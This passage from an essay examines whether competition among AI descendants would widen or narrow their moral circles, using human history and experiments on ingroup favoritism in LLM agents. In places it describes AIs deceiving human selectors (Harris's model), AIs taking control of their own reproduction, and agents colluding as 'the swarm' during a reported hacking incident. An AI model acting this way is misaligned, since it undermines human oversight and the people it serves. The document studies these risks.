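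The dead have perhaps lost the most moral standing. Greek and Roman families kept land partly because their ancestors were buried there and the living owed them offerings. Europeans later ground up Egyptian mummies to make brown paint. William of Wykeham founded New College, Oxford, in 1379 largely so that its members would pray for his soul, and he provided for ten chaplains, three clerks and sixteen choristers. By the time Richard Dawkins described the arrangement in *The God Delusion*, the college had one chaplain and no clerks, and the prayers for Wykeham had fallen to two a year.

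Some items on this list reflect changed beliefs about facts. Gwern quotes C. S. Lewis's remark that a man who stops setting mousetraps because he thinks there are no mice is not being humane. Likewise, a man who stops making sacrifices because he no longer believes in gods is not being callous. Gertler (2019), in *The Narrowing Circle (Gwern)*, separates such cases from those where people have become more hostile to a group or have found new ways to exploit it. David Moss replies to Gertler that beings rarely drop out of consideration altogether in modern societies, but the amount of concern they receive rises and falls all the time. If a moral circle includes how much each being counts, these changes also widen or narrow it.

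Disbelief in their existence can explain why people stopped honoring gods, but it can't explain neglect of the dead, since nobody doubts that Wykeham existed and wanted prayers. Most of his successors probably doubt that prayers do him any good. But many people who honored gods and ancestors also believed they could reward or punish the living, so part of what looks like a wide moral circle was cooperation. Offerings declined as people stopped expecting anything in return.

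Wykeham's case also bears on the idea that humans could help AI systems now in exchange for protection later. He paid in full and chose an institution that has lasted for more than six centuries, yet its members gradually stopped saying the prayers he had paid for. Such arrangements don't always fail. Benjamin Franklin left 2,000 pounds to grow for two centuries, and it had become millions of dollars by 1990. But Franklin's money benefited living people much more than praying for Wykeham did.

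Gwern's clearest example of slack concerns treason. The United States has not executed anyone for treason in decades, although people still spy on it for foreign powers. Gwern suspects this is because a country with friendly neighbors, two oceans and an enormous military has little to fear from traitors, rather than because Americans have become more merciful. Gwern also suspects the mercy would vanish if the country were in real danger.

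### Factory farming in rich societies

Factory farming is the hardest case to reconcile with the idea that wealth and knowledge widen moral circles on their own. Humans now kill tens of billions of farmed land animals a year, most of them chickens. Industrial farming developed in some of the richest and safest societies in history, and as it spread, scientists gathered better evidence that animals feel pain and fear.

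This doesn't necessarily mean people care less about animals than they used to. *The moral circle is not a circle* argues that farmed animals were already far outside the circle when factory farming began. Gertler assumes that earlier societies, which enjoyed bear-baiting, would have built factory farms if they had known how. On this view, concern stayed low while people's power to exploit animals grew. Buchanan and Powell could still be right that sympathy for animals has spread, because sympathy can grow in one part of society while the number of suffering animals grows faster.

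The case also shows that whoever makes the decision must have the slack. A rich country could easily afford to give its chickens more room, but a farmer who does so alone has higher costs than the neighbors and may go out of business, since many customers buy the cheapest eggs. A common rule can remove this disadvantage. The European Union banned barren battery cages for all its egg producers from 2012, so none could lawfully use them to undersell the others, though imports from outside the Union can still undercut them all.

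### Telling the two causes apart

Wealth, safety and inclusion tend to occur together, as we would expect if slack produces inclusion or if inclusion produces success. Buchanan and Powell think causes run in both directions. The philosopher Hanno Sauer's account in *Moral Teleology* is closer to the competitive-success explanation. He argues that cultural evolution favors moral improvement, and that circles widen when societies grow larger and admit more people to the benefits of cooperation. In his view, a wider circle is often a by-product of other gains. Some observations could help tell the two explanations apart.

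| Observation | If slack widens circles | If inclusive societies win | The record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which came first | Wealth and safety | Inclusion | Wealth began rising before mass movements for slaves and animals; unclear for fairness in trade |
| A sudden threat to an inclusive society | Concern narrows | Societies that narrow their concern later fall behind | Concern often narrows; the later effect is unclear |
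| Who gains protection | Even those with nothing to offer | Mostly possible workers, customers and allies | Mostly possible partners; animals have gained some laws and much sympathy |
| A rich, safe society whose rivals disappear | Concern stays wide or grows | Nothing punishes exclusion, so concern may drift | No clear case |

The effect of a sudden threat is the most informative of these. A frightened society may narrow its concern and then lose trade and allies as a result, so evidence of quick narrowing doesn't refute the idea that wider concern helps societies compete. To test that idea, researchers would have to follow many societies through comparable shocks and see whether those that stayed open did better decades later. The defeat of Germany, Italy and Japan in the Second World War doesn't settle the question, because it is one case and the victors included Stalin's Soviet Union.

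Competition probably widened different circles than wealth and safety did. It seems to have rewarded fair dealing with people who could buy, sell, work or fight, and the market experiments fit this best. Concern for beings who could do none of these things has mostly spread where people had wealth and safety to spare, and even there people have often set it aside when exploitation was profitable. Harsh competition among AI descendants could therefore widen the range of beings they cooperate with while narrowing their moral circles.

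How far this applies to AI descendants depends on why slack made humans more generous. Humans may become less generous under threat because evolution made their generosity depend on how much danger they faced in childhood. Artificial minds might have no such mechanism, so a lineage could remain just as concerned about outsiders in the middle of a war. But any agent with little to spare gives up more of what it needs when it helps, whatever its psychology. And if rivals could replace it, even a rich lineage would risk losing its place by helping outsiders, much as a farmer who gives chickens more room risks being undercut by farmers who don't.

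## What changes when the competitors are digital minds

The models and the historical evidence are about humans, who can't copy themselves, see into one another's minds or live for thousands of years. AI descendants might be able to do all three. They might also merge, and some might become far more powerful than the rest. Several of these differences would make cooperation easier, but they would affect moral circles in different ways.

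### Conditions for cooperative values

According to one hopeful argument, AIs in a world of many competitors might arrive at values similar to ours. Human kindness, loyalty and anger at cheats evolved because groups whose members help one another beat individuals who fight alone. Many other mammals show affection and play, and cooperation has evolved independently many times. The argument depends on at least six conditions, and AI societies might meet some of them much better than humans do but fail to meet others.

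| Condition | Why cooperative values depend on it | Outlook for AI societies |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | An agent stronger than all the others together doesn't need allies | Uncertain, because gaps in ability could become enormous |
| Dealings that benefit both sides | If one side's gain is always the other's loss, there is nothing to cooperate on | Usually met, but less so between agents that each want only one thing |
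| Cheating is possible, but others can punish it | Anger and a sense of fairness help people deter cheats | Possibly broken, if agents can read one another's minds and so rule out cheating |
| Memory and reputation | Agents have to know who helped and who cheated | Met better than among humans |
| Communication | Large groups use it to make and enforce agreements | Met far better, if minds can send their internal states to one another directly |
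| Limited computing power | Agents that can't work out every case follow general rules, such as "don't steal" | Possibly broken by agents that can calculate exactly when stealing pays |

If cheating became impossible, or if agents could calculate in every case whether to cooperate, cooperation could continue and even spread, but the values that now support it would no longer be needed. Members of an AI society could cooperate very widely and keep every agreement without caring about anyone. Companies already come close to this. They have reputations, sign contracts and form alliances, but have no feelings toward their partners.

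Limited computing power may also protect concern for others less than the table suggests, because an agent doesn't need superhuman intelligence to drop a rule that no longer serves it. Someone who moves from France to Britain starts driving on the other side of the road at once. An agent that is honest only because honesty usually benefits it can make exceptions just as easily. To stay loyal after circumstances change, it would have to value its partners for their own sake, and competition might reward habitual loyalty without ever making agents care about their partners in that way.

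### Minds that can read one another

Inspection could let strangers cooperate. A newly created mind has no track record, but another mind could examine its code to find out whether it returns help. In Nowak's condition for indirect reciprocity, *q* > *c*/*b*, *q* would then be the chance that inspection exposes a defector. But an agent might display harmless code while running something else, and a powerful mind might be able to read weaker minds that can't read it. Today's AI systems are also hard for anyone to read. Boudry and Friederich compare AI engineers to breeders before modern genetics, who sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accident.

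How competition affects moral circles depends on how precisely agents can edit themselves. Baumard and colleagues compared two partners, Ann, who is sincere, and Bob, who is calculating. They expected Ann to be the better partner because Bob might cheat when he could gain from it. If Bob were an AI, he could write a commitment to his partners into his own code and let them check it. They would then have no reason to prefer Ann, and Bob's commitment needn't cover anyone else. If the parts of a mind turn out to be too interconnected for such narrow edits, an agent might have to become generally caring to prove itself trustworthy, and inspection would favor wider concern.

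Inspection would also let selection act on private attitudes. A coalition whose members pool and reinvest everything they produce would grow faster if nobody gave anything to outsiders. Its members might therefore search one another's minds for sympathy with outsiders and expel anyone who had it, even those who had never acted on it. The same technology that lets strangers trust each other would let a closed group enforce loyalty more thoroughly than any human group could.

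### Minds that can copy themselves

Empires stop growing partly because rulers can't fully trust the people they send out. A pharaoh's general may try to take the throne, and his tax collectors may keep the taxes. An AI could send copies of itself and stay in constant contact with them, which could allow much larger groups to hold together. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives an example of AI agents already cooperating on a large scale. OpenAI announced that roughly 10,000 of its agents, sharing their intermediate findings, had reached a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in about 88 hours. The system then spent 17 hours formalizing and verifying the solution with a computer proof checker.

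A lineage that can copy its own workers has less need of outsiders. Suppose a job is worth 10 units to the lineage, and a copy could do it for 2. The lineage would then pay an outsider at most 2, so an outsider who needed 3 to survive could not live on the wage. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Carlsmith (2025) expects human labor to end up in this position for almost every kind of work. Carlsmith adds that human values could still direct the work that AIs do, much as parents who hire a security guard direct the guard to protect their children.

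Copies of one mind are a tight group, but they might still leave one another out of their moral circles. If they all shared one goal, they would cooperate perfectly and could still delete each other without regret at the end of a task, as a body sheds skin cells.

Distance would eventually divide copies of the same digital mind. Light takes more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun, so a copy there would wait more than eight years for a reply from the Solar System. In that time it could redesign itself many times and become a rival. A lineage that worried about this might refuse to send copies that far, which would leave distant regions to lineages that worried less.

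### Minds that can merge

Minds with different goals could also combine into one mind that pursues both sets of goals. For example, two lineages might have 100 units of resources between them, and a war would destroy 20. The stronger lineage has an 80 percent chance of winning and taking everything that remains, so war would leave it with 64 units on average and the weaker one with 16. If they merge, they can devote 80 units to the stronger lineage's goals and 20 to the weaker one's, so both do better than by fighting.

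A merged mind might attract new members by offering values that many different minds can accept. Liberal societies let people with very different beliefs live and trade together, which arguably helped these societies outcompete many rivals in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. As merged minds grew, tolerant values could spread in the same way.

But the terms of a merger depend on each side's bargaining power. A being with no resources and no power to do harm would get no weight unless some member already cared about it. If a member did care, merging could protect that being better than continued competition would. A lineage that cared about animals and had 1 percent of the bargaining power could secure 1 percent of the merged mind's resources for them. Rivals inside the merger could no longer outgrow this lineage, because the agreement would fix its share. But the lineage would have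 to merge while it still had bargaining power, and the merged mind would have to keep honoring the agreement once it could rewrite itself.

A merged mind could be peaceful internally and still attack others, just as a lion's cells cooperate almost perfectly while the lion eats zebras. Without internal conflict, the mind would have more resources for fighting its neighbors, as groups of parochial altruists did in Choi and Bowles's model of war.

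Merging with AI wouldn't guarantee moral concern for humans. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* describes a proposal by Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg that humans and AI could one day function as a single evolutionary individual. They compare this to the fusion of two ancient microbes that formed the first complex cells. One became the mitochondria, which supply most complex cells with energy. Mitochondria have been enormously successful by the standards of natural selection, but they have lost most of their genes and can't live on their own. Humans could likewise become a useful part of something that gave no weight to their interests.

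### Great differences in power and very long lives

The strongest agent may still be weaker than all the others together. If the strongest lineage has 40 percent of all military power, the rest can still defeat it by uniting. Similarly, when a species becomes very common, other species have more to gain from evolving ways to eat or infect it. Thousands of plankton species coexist even though they compete fiercely in fairly uniform water. Carlsmith points out that there may not even be a single ranking of competitors, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land.

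These checks protect agents that can strengthen a coalition. If humans had a thousandth of the total power, they would rarely decide which coalition won, so few lineages would gain by seeking their support.

Some relationships remain caring despite a great difference in power. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* summarizes a July 2025 talk in which Richard Ngo suggested the bond between parents and children as a model for relationships between very unequal beings. But kin selection explains much of parents' concern for their children, and it would not lead AIs to care about humans. Designers would have to build in concern for humans, and that concern would have to survive whatever competition followed.

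Competition can even reduce concern for a group's own members. At the same workshop, Morgan MacInnes argued, in work with Allan Dafoe, that technological competition sometimes pushes states to weaken protections for their citizens. Liam Patell responded with a game-theoretic argument that citizens' welfare can survive under certain conditions, such as when only two states compete. A lineage under pressure from many rivals might likewise abandon its less productive members.

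Very long lives should make reciprocity easier. Agents that expect to deal with each other for millennia are almost certain to meet again and have no final round in which cheating is safe. But longer relationships don't prevent the gradual shrinking of gifts that Efferson and colleagues found. Perfect memory would also preserve grudges that humans would forget after sixty years.

Patience can also make conquest more attractive. Suppose a war uses up 50 units of resources and brings in 1 unit a year afterward. An agent that plans ten years ahead would avoid the war, while one that plans a thousand years ahead would expect a net gain of 950 units. And a long life gives an agent no reason to help those who can never return the favor.

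### Breeders and blind competition

Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to domestication, and they distinguish domesticated populations from feral ones by who controls reproduction. Breeders made many dogs gentle by killing aggressive animals or preventing them from mating, so gentleness helped a dog reproduce. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most choose their own mates. AI systems still count as domesticated, because people decide which to copy and which to retire. In blind competition, a trait spreads if it leads to more copies, whether or not anyone wants it.

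Intense competition among animal breeders or AI companies doesn't have to produce aggressive animals or dangerous machines. Boudry and Friederich point out that airlines compete hard for customers, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers and regulators punish companies for accidents. They concede that AI is harder to regulate, since it has many more uses than an airplane and engineers understand it less well.

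Domestication also doesn't guarantee kindness to outsiders. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. Breeders tend to produce the loyalties they want, which may be narrower than the moral circle they would defend. A farmer might buy a system that looks after the farmer's family and is polite to strangers but ignores the welfare of the chickens it manages.

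People choosing among AIs can select only for traits they can detect. In Harris's model, humans allocate computing power to AIs based partly on their real capability and partly on how well they deceive humans. The two traits contribute separately to an AI's fitness and evolve independently. Under conditions that drive total fitness to its highest reachable value, both traits reach their maximum. An AI that only pretended to care about others could therefore do as well as one that really cared.

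Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on well-defined tasks instead of by human judgment. This would remove the reward for deceiving human judges. But concern for outsiders is hard to test objectively, and a test that left it out would not select for it.

People might also stop selecting among AIs. Lo and Zhao, in their work on human-AI coexistence, argue that judging AIs and directing help to those that benefit people is itself a public-goods problem. If checking a system takes 1 unit of effort and produces 20 units of benefit shared equally among 100 people, the person who checks gets back only 0.2. Those who leave the work to others do better, and their behavior spreads.

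Domestication would end when AIs controlled their own reproduction. This could happen suddenly, if systems began copying themselves and competing for computing time, or gradually, if people let AIs decide which AIs to run. According to HUN-REN, Müller and colleagues recommend complete, centralized human control over AI reproduction to prevent this.

Boudry and Friederich doubt that blind selection would take over even then. Superintelligent AIs could plan their own evolution, probably with more foresight than any human breeder. AIs that wanted their successors to care about outsiders could design them to do so.

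Planning speeds up change, but selection still operates. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao study two lineages in an environment that is in one of two states each generation. Every agent bets on a state in advance, and only those who bet correctly reproduce. In the long run, a lineage grows fastest when it bets on each state as often as that state occurs. In one set of simulations, the first state's probability rose from 40 to 60 percent when only one agent in 10,000 belonged to the lineage suited to the new odds. The table gives the average time to eliminate 99 percent of the growth lost to outdated betting.

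| How the population adapts | Generations |
|---|---|
| Selection alone | 145 |
| Selection, with agents that learn and pass on what they learn | 22 |
| The same, with agents that also design and test a variant of themselves each generation | 6.2 |

Agents that aim at the wrong target reach it just as quickly, but the lineage with the right mix of bets then slowly outgrows them. Lo and Zhao intend this as a warning about flawed tests of AI, but the same calculation applies to AIs that deliberately aim for something other than maximum growth, such as sparing outsiders. If the best mix is 60 percent and a lineage stays at 55 percent, their formula implies that it will typically fall to half its rival's size in about 136 generations. At 59 percent, this takes about 3,300 generations, because the lost growth rises roughly with the square of the deviation. Small kindnesses that only change how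 a lineage acts could therefore survive for a very long time. Gifts of resources are harder to sustain, because even a small gift slows growth in proportion to its size.

### Would selection on values ever stop?

If an AI could pass its goals on to its successors exactly, its concern for others would not fade through careless redesign. The transmission term in Price's equation would be zero, but the selection term would remain, so caring lineages would still become a smaller share of the population if they grew more slowly than others. In Harris's model, lines of exact copies can take over the population, but nearly all the survivors are close to the highest reachable fitness. Selection on values would end only if lineages with different goals grew equally fast, as they would under the strategy-stealing assumption.

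Keeping goals stable also takes time. Suppose each new design takes ten months to develop and doubles a lineage's productivity, but a careful lineage spends two more months checking that the design shares its values. After ten years, the careful lineage has completed ten designs and a careless rival twelve, so the rival is four times as productive. Carlsmith lists indifference to changing values among the advantages that a rival could have over agents with good values.

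Complete carelessness has a drawback too, because a lineage that passes on nothing reliably will have no descendants like itself. Selection may therefore favor moderate stability. Careless lineages probably do best where unclaimed resources are plentiful and designs are too new to check thoroughly, while careful lineages should do better in crowded regions with familiar technology.

A single dominant power could end competition between lineages by preventing rivals from arising. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require considerable limits on competition, at least against agents that want only growth, but warns that such control could bring tyranny or stagnation. The dominant power would also have to control its own parts. Copies inside it might compete for computing time, and any that began multiplying for their own benefit would act like a cancer. Its colonies around other stars could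 change their goals years before anyone at home found out.

If one power did manage all this, its moral circle could last indefinitely, since no rival would remain to punish its generosity or its cruelty. A power that took control early might still have much of the concern its designers gave it. One that won after a thousand generations of unsupervised competition would be more likely to have whatever values helped it win.

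## Whether today's AI agents favor their own group

Selection can only work on the dispositions that agents already have. Experiments with LLM agents, large language models set up to make choices and act, give some idea of their current dispositions. Unlike experiments in which agents reproduce or die out, these show only the starting point for selection, because how an agent treats outsiders doesn't affect how many copies are made of it. But the starting point can affect the result. In the simulations by Gross and colleagues, universal cooperation won once universal cooperators were a majority.

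### Eight copies in two groups

Around 1970, the psychologist Henri Tajfel found that people favor their own group even when the groups are based on something trivial, such as which of two abstract painters they prefer. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, ran similar experiments with LLM agents. Each society has eight agents that run on the same model. Chen splits them into two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold, and identifies each agent only by a handle such as A3. In each of ten rounds, every agent divides ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and keeps a log of what it gave and received. Each agent then makes a series of one-off allocations. Favoritism is the points an agent gives the insider minus the points it gives the outsider, so an agent that gives 8 and 2 scores 6.

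This design separates two possible causes. The effect of the label is the favoritism that appears when agents know one another's groups but have no shared history. The effect of history is what the ten rounds add when the labels are visible. Chen also used two versions of the task. In the costless version, the agent has to give all ten points away. In the costly version, it can keep as many as it likes. One of the smaller models, gpt-4.1-mini, gave these results:

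| Favoritism, in points out of 10 | Costless giving | Costly giving |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the group label alone | 6.23 | 1.84 |
| Effect added by ten rounds of history | 0.42 | 3.77 |

When agents could not keep points for themselves, a group label alone led them to split the points about 8 to 2 in favor of their own group, so adding a history could make little difference. When they could keep points, agents without a history kept about four and divided the rest fairly evenly between the groups. Chen suggests that models act out their group membership when they choose between two groups with nothing to lose, and mostly stop when giving leaves them with fewer points.

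The same pattern appeared in most of the 15 OpenAI models Chen tested. The label's effect shrank in all 12 models where it had been large, from a median of about 6 points to about 2. With points at stake, history increased favoritism in 13 of the 15 models, and by about 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of them. History also affected how agents treated strangers, as long as the strangers carried a group label.

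Agents were more generous overall once they had a history. Across 13 models, they kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points before they had one and at most 2.8 afterward. But with a history, agents running on most of the newer models gave points only to insiders.

The agents learned to favor their own group even though insiders and outsiders were copies of the same model. Kin selection would favor help between exact copies, but only if they could recognize each other, and these agents saw only handles and group names. Copies in an AI lineage could also split into rival camps if they identified one another by team rather than by descent.

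### Copying the group

Chen replaced the ten live rounds with scripted ones to find out what agents were learning from their history. In one script each group favored itself, in another everyone split evenly, and in a third the agent's own group favored the other group. In the fourth, groups favored themselves, except that one insider had been stingy to the agent and one outsider had been generous. The agent then had to choose between those two. The table gives the favoritism that followed for five of the eighteen models; a negative number means the outsider got more.

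| Model | Each group favors itself | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favors the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| gpt-6-astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

Favoritism nearly disappeared when agents had seen equal treatment, and it reversed in every model when they had seen their own group favor outsiders. Chen concludes that the agents have no fixed attachment to their group but copy what they have seen its members do, using group labels to decide which strangers to treat the same way.

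Three of these models had split points evenly in the live rounds. In 590 of 592 replies, gpt-6-astra gave five points to each side. But both it and Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed strong favoritism after a script in which each group favored itself. Astra had been fair in the live rounds because all eight agents opened with even splits and then copied one another. It scored 0.2 when Chen showed it only its own past favoritism and 5.0 when it saw only other agents' favoritism. A society of such agents might stay fair indefinitely if left alone but become partisan soon after biased agents joined it.

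Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, copying generosity toward the other group but hardly copying favoritism toward its own. We can't tell from Chen's experiments where this difference came from, but they show that a model can be disposed to resist its group's example. A breeder selecting for impartiality would need models with such a disposition.

An individual's record could also outweigh the group's. When the insider had been stingy and the outsider generous, the eleven stronger OpenAI models gave more to the outsider, but the four smallest still favored the insider. Keeping track of individuals may therefore weaken favoritism among AI descendants, as it did in the simulation by De and colleagues, but it would help only outsiders who have had a chance to build a record.

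Conformity could matter more for selection than favoritism. In the models of group competition, migration makes groups more alike, but agents that conform would adopt the habits of the group they joined. When Chen moved agents to a new group, agents running on 14 of 15 AI models favored strangers with the new group's label over strangers with the old one. If AI descendants behaved like this, groups could stay different despite heavy migration, and competition between them would be more powerful than in Choi and Bowles's model. That competition would spread the winning groups' customs, whether fair or hostile.

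### Threat, betrayal and wealth

Chen also tested some of the conditions that seem to widen or narrow human concern. In one script, the other group excluded, blamed and robbed the agent's group for five rounds. Buchanan and Powell would expect people in that position to favor their own group more. The models' favoritism did not change consistently, rising by 2.4 points on gpt-4o and falling by 2.0 on gpt-5.1. Some models already gave their own group nearly everything, so their favoritism had little room to grow. Even so, the result gives some support to the idea that artificial minds may lack the human response to threat.

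Betrayal by an agent's own group had a much clearer effect. When two members of the group targeted an agent and the rest went along, agents on 12 of 15 models gave far less even to insiders who had taken no part. They kept eight or nine of their ten points and mostly didn't turn to the other group, so they barely cooperated with anyone.

A public reprimand from the rest of the group did the most to repair the damage. Fifteen rounds later, gpt-5.6-terra favored insiders by 2.3 points if nothing had been done, 6.1 if the culprits had apologized, 6.9 if they had returned the points and 9.3 if the group had reprimanded them. Conformity would predict this, since a reprimand is evidence of how the group as a whole behaves. The strongest models still gave the culprits themselves almost nothing.

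In another experiment, three groups started with very different amounts of wealth. With gpt-4.1, favoritism averaged 5.5 points in the poorest group and 1.2 in the richest. Having more to spare seems to have reduced favoritism, but the rich agents also kept more for themselves, so outsiders didn't necessarily gain. Agents were also reluctant to leave a group that had treated them well. Chen made 2,304 free offers to change groups, and with eight of the fifteen models, no agent accepted.

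### Humans as the other group

In Chen's societies, every outsider was another AI agent. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents treat human outsiders the same way. They gave 64 agents running on gpt-4o-mini the role of students at the same school. In one condition, they split the agents into two groups. In the other, they put all 64 in one group and told them that the other group was entirely human.

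Each agent divided points between an insider and an outsider by choosing one of 13 columns. Column 7 gave the two about the same number of points, and lower-numbered columns gave the insider more and the outsider less. The researchers varied how many points the outsider lost for each point the insider gained.

| Outsider's loss per point gained by the insider | Average column, AI outsiders | Average column, human outsiders |
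|---|---|---|
| About 2 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| About ½ | 2.8 | 7.0 |

When both recipients belonged to the same group, agents chose about column 6.8 on average. Compared with that baseline, they favored insiders over AI outsiders under all three schemes, most strongly where doing so did the least damage. Under the first scheme, this went beyond withholding help, because every column below 7 took points from the outsider. But the agents had no other way to give an insider anything, so their choices don't show that they wanted to hurt outsiders.

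The favoritism disappeared when the outsiders were human, but it returned when Wang and colleagues led agents to doubt that the humans were real. In the most extreme case, the average choice fell to column 2.2, more partisan than any result in the contest between AI groups. The paper's title is therefore a little misleading, because the agents did not knowingly favor AIs over humans. Once they stopped believing that the supposed humans were real, they treated them as they treated other AI agents. That could still harm real people, since an agent working online often can't confirm whom it is dealing with.

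Wang and colleagues think that models absorb group favoritism from human text and hold it back only when they recognize a human. If so, a rule specific to humans protects them, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it would extend to other beings. The favoritism may be smaller than it looks, because the agents gave up nothing whichever column they chose. Chen tested the same model and found that the effect of a label alone fell from 2.7 points to 1.5 when giving left the agent with less. Nobody has repeated the comparison between humans and AIs under that condition in these experiments, so we don't know whether agents would still treat humans fairly if doing so reduced their own points.

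### Whose answers agents trust

An agent can also favor its group by giving more weight to its members' opinions. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) adapts an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which people judged the lengths of lines after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. They went along with the wrong answer about a third of the time. In the new version, each of 12 openly available models first answers a question alone. If it answers correctly, it sees the question again with the answers of seven other participants, who all make the same mistake. The questions cover nine kinds of task, from comparing lines to college-level science.

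| Who gives the wrong answer | Model adopts it, answering at once | Model adopts it after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Seven unlabeled participants | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Seven AI assistants | 17.4% | 8.1% |
| Seven humans | 11.8% | 7.4% |
| Six AI assistants, while one human gives the right answer | 20.0% | 6.9% |

Models that answered immediately followed AI peers significantly more often than unlabeled ones, but they did not follow human peers significantly less often than unlabeled ones. The models may have assumed that unlabeled participants were human, which would explain why those two rates are close. A human who gave the right answer didn't help models resist the AI majority. They sided with it in 20 percent of cases, compared with about 14 percent when an unlabeled participant dissented from an unlabeled group.

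Asking the models to reason before answering removed most of these differences. That makes the finding less worrying for current frontier models, which usually reason before they act, though companies may turn reasoning off to save money. The models tested were also fairly small and not among the most recent.

Trusting someone's answers is different from caring about their interests. A person may trust a doctor's judgment far more than a child's but care much more about the child. But the result bears on how much influence humans would have in a society of AI agents. An agent that discounted human objections could value human welfare for its own sake and still override what people said they wanted.

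### A taste for machine-written text

Agents may also prefer the work of other AIs without knowing who produced it. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five language models write their own versions. They then asked the same models to choose between two items, one with a human's description and one with a model's, though both descriptions were of the same item. They showed each pair in both orders because some models tend to pick whatever comes first.

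A preference for the machine's version might only show that it was better written, so the researchers also asked people to choose without telling them who had written what. For descriptions by GPT-4, the results were:

| Item | Models chose the AI-written description | People chose the AI-written description |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

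The gap was smaller for papers and films than for products, and it disappeared for films when the older GPT-3.5 wrote the text. The human figures come from 13 research assistants, six for each kind of item, so they are only a rough guide to what people in general prefer.

The same data can show whether models prefer their own writing to that of other models. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) compared how often each model chose its own text over a human's with how often it chose another model's. The difference was 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance, and the data make a preference of more than about 4 points unlikely. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and so has a commercial interest in the question, but the calculation uses the original researchers' public data. It covers only models released by 2024.

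Some other studies do find that models favor their own output. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, studied job applications, where candidates and employers may both use AI. According to the University of Maryland's Smith School (2026), they found that models used in hiring may systematically prefer résumés written by the same model. Żatuchin also reviews experiments where models grade other models' answers, and in some of these, models of the same family get an advantage of about 3 to 12 points. Whether a model favors its own kind therefore seems to depend on the task.

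In the data from Laurito and colleagues, the preference for AI text in general is far larger than the preference for text from a model's own family. A general preference would help every AI lineage at the expense of humans who write for themselves, while a preference for one's own family would set lineages against one another.

Such a preference could affect selection even if it doesn't come from loyalty. When AI agents choose what to buy, sellers who use AI to write their descriptions would get more of the revenue, and some of that revenue would pay for more AI. Laurito and colleagues also describe a more speculative future in which AI-based businesses gradually come to deal mostly with one another. Humans would then meet these agents less often and have fewer chances to earn their trust, so direct reciprocity would weaken even if no agent wished humans harm.

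### Wording, imitation and real stakes

Small changes in the instructions can alter how much favoritism a model shows. When Chen rewrote the costly task in plain prose, the effect of history on gpt-4.1-mini, the best-documented example, fell from 3.77 points to −0.10. On nine stronger models, history added more than 2 points under all four of Chen's wordings. The evidence that history matters comes mainly from those nine models, and the exact size of the effect on weaker models means little.

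Models might also just be imitating people. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, asked 77 models to complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models, which are trained only to predict text, favored their own group and disparaged others. So did some of the models with further training in how to behave. When given a famous psychology experiment, a model may even reproduce the published result from its training data.

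Chen answers that a model merely repeating the textbook result would not favor outsiders after watching its own group do so. This is a good reply, but going along with one's group is also a human habit, and models could have learned it from the same text. For selection, whether a habit persists matters more than where it came from. If later models learn more from the conduct of other AIs than from human writing, their habits could move away from ours in either direction.

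A more serious problem is that the agents have little at stake. Even in the version of Chen's task where giving points away lowers an agent's own total, the agent can't use points to buy computing time or copy itself, so its choices may not predict what it would do with resources it needed. The tests also don't include any being that could never return a favor, so we can learn something from them about whom agents cooperate with, but very little about whom they include in their moral circle.

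Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. Soffer and colleagues cite investigations of a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the platform Hugging Face. The agents began to collaborate without being told to, called themselves "the swarm" and "the collective", and came under strong pressure to conform, to the point of sacrificing themselves for the group. This is a single case with no comparison, but nobody had sorted the agents into teams.

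## What selection does to populations of AI agents in experiments

In the societies that Chen set up, agents often favored their own group, but nothing they did affected which of them survived. Other researchers have added selection. Their agents play a game for points, the better scorers survive or attract imitators, and the researchers track the mix of strategies across generations. They don't retrain the models between generations. An agent inherits only a piece of text, such as a strategy or a set of instructions, or the choice of which model to run on.

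### Ten generations of giving

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, used models that are now long out of date, but their experiment shows the method clearly. One generation goes like this:

1. Twelve agents, all running on the same model, read the rules, and each writes a strategy in one sentence.
2. Every agent starts with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, the agents meet in pairs, and one agent in each pair decides how much to give. The other receives twice that amount. Agents alternate between giving and receiving.
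3. The six agents with the most units survive.
4. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, write their own versions and join the survivors for the next generation.

No two agents meet twice, so a giver can benefit only through its reputation. Before deciding, it sees how much the recipient gave in its last turn as giver, how much the agent that received that gift had given before, and so on, up to three rounds back. In one example, an agent with 74 units meets one with 56 that just gave away 60 percent of its units. If the first agent gives half, it drops to 37 units and the second gains twice the amount given, rising to 130. Agents would finish with an average of 30,720 units if everyone always gave everything, and 10 if nobody gave.

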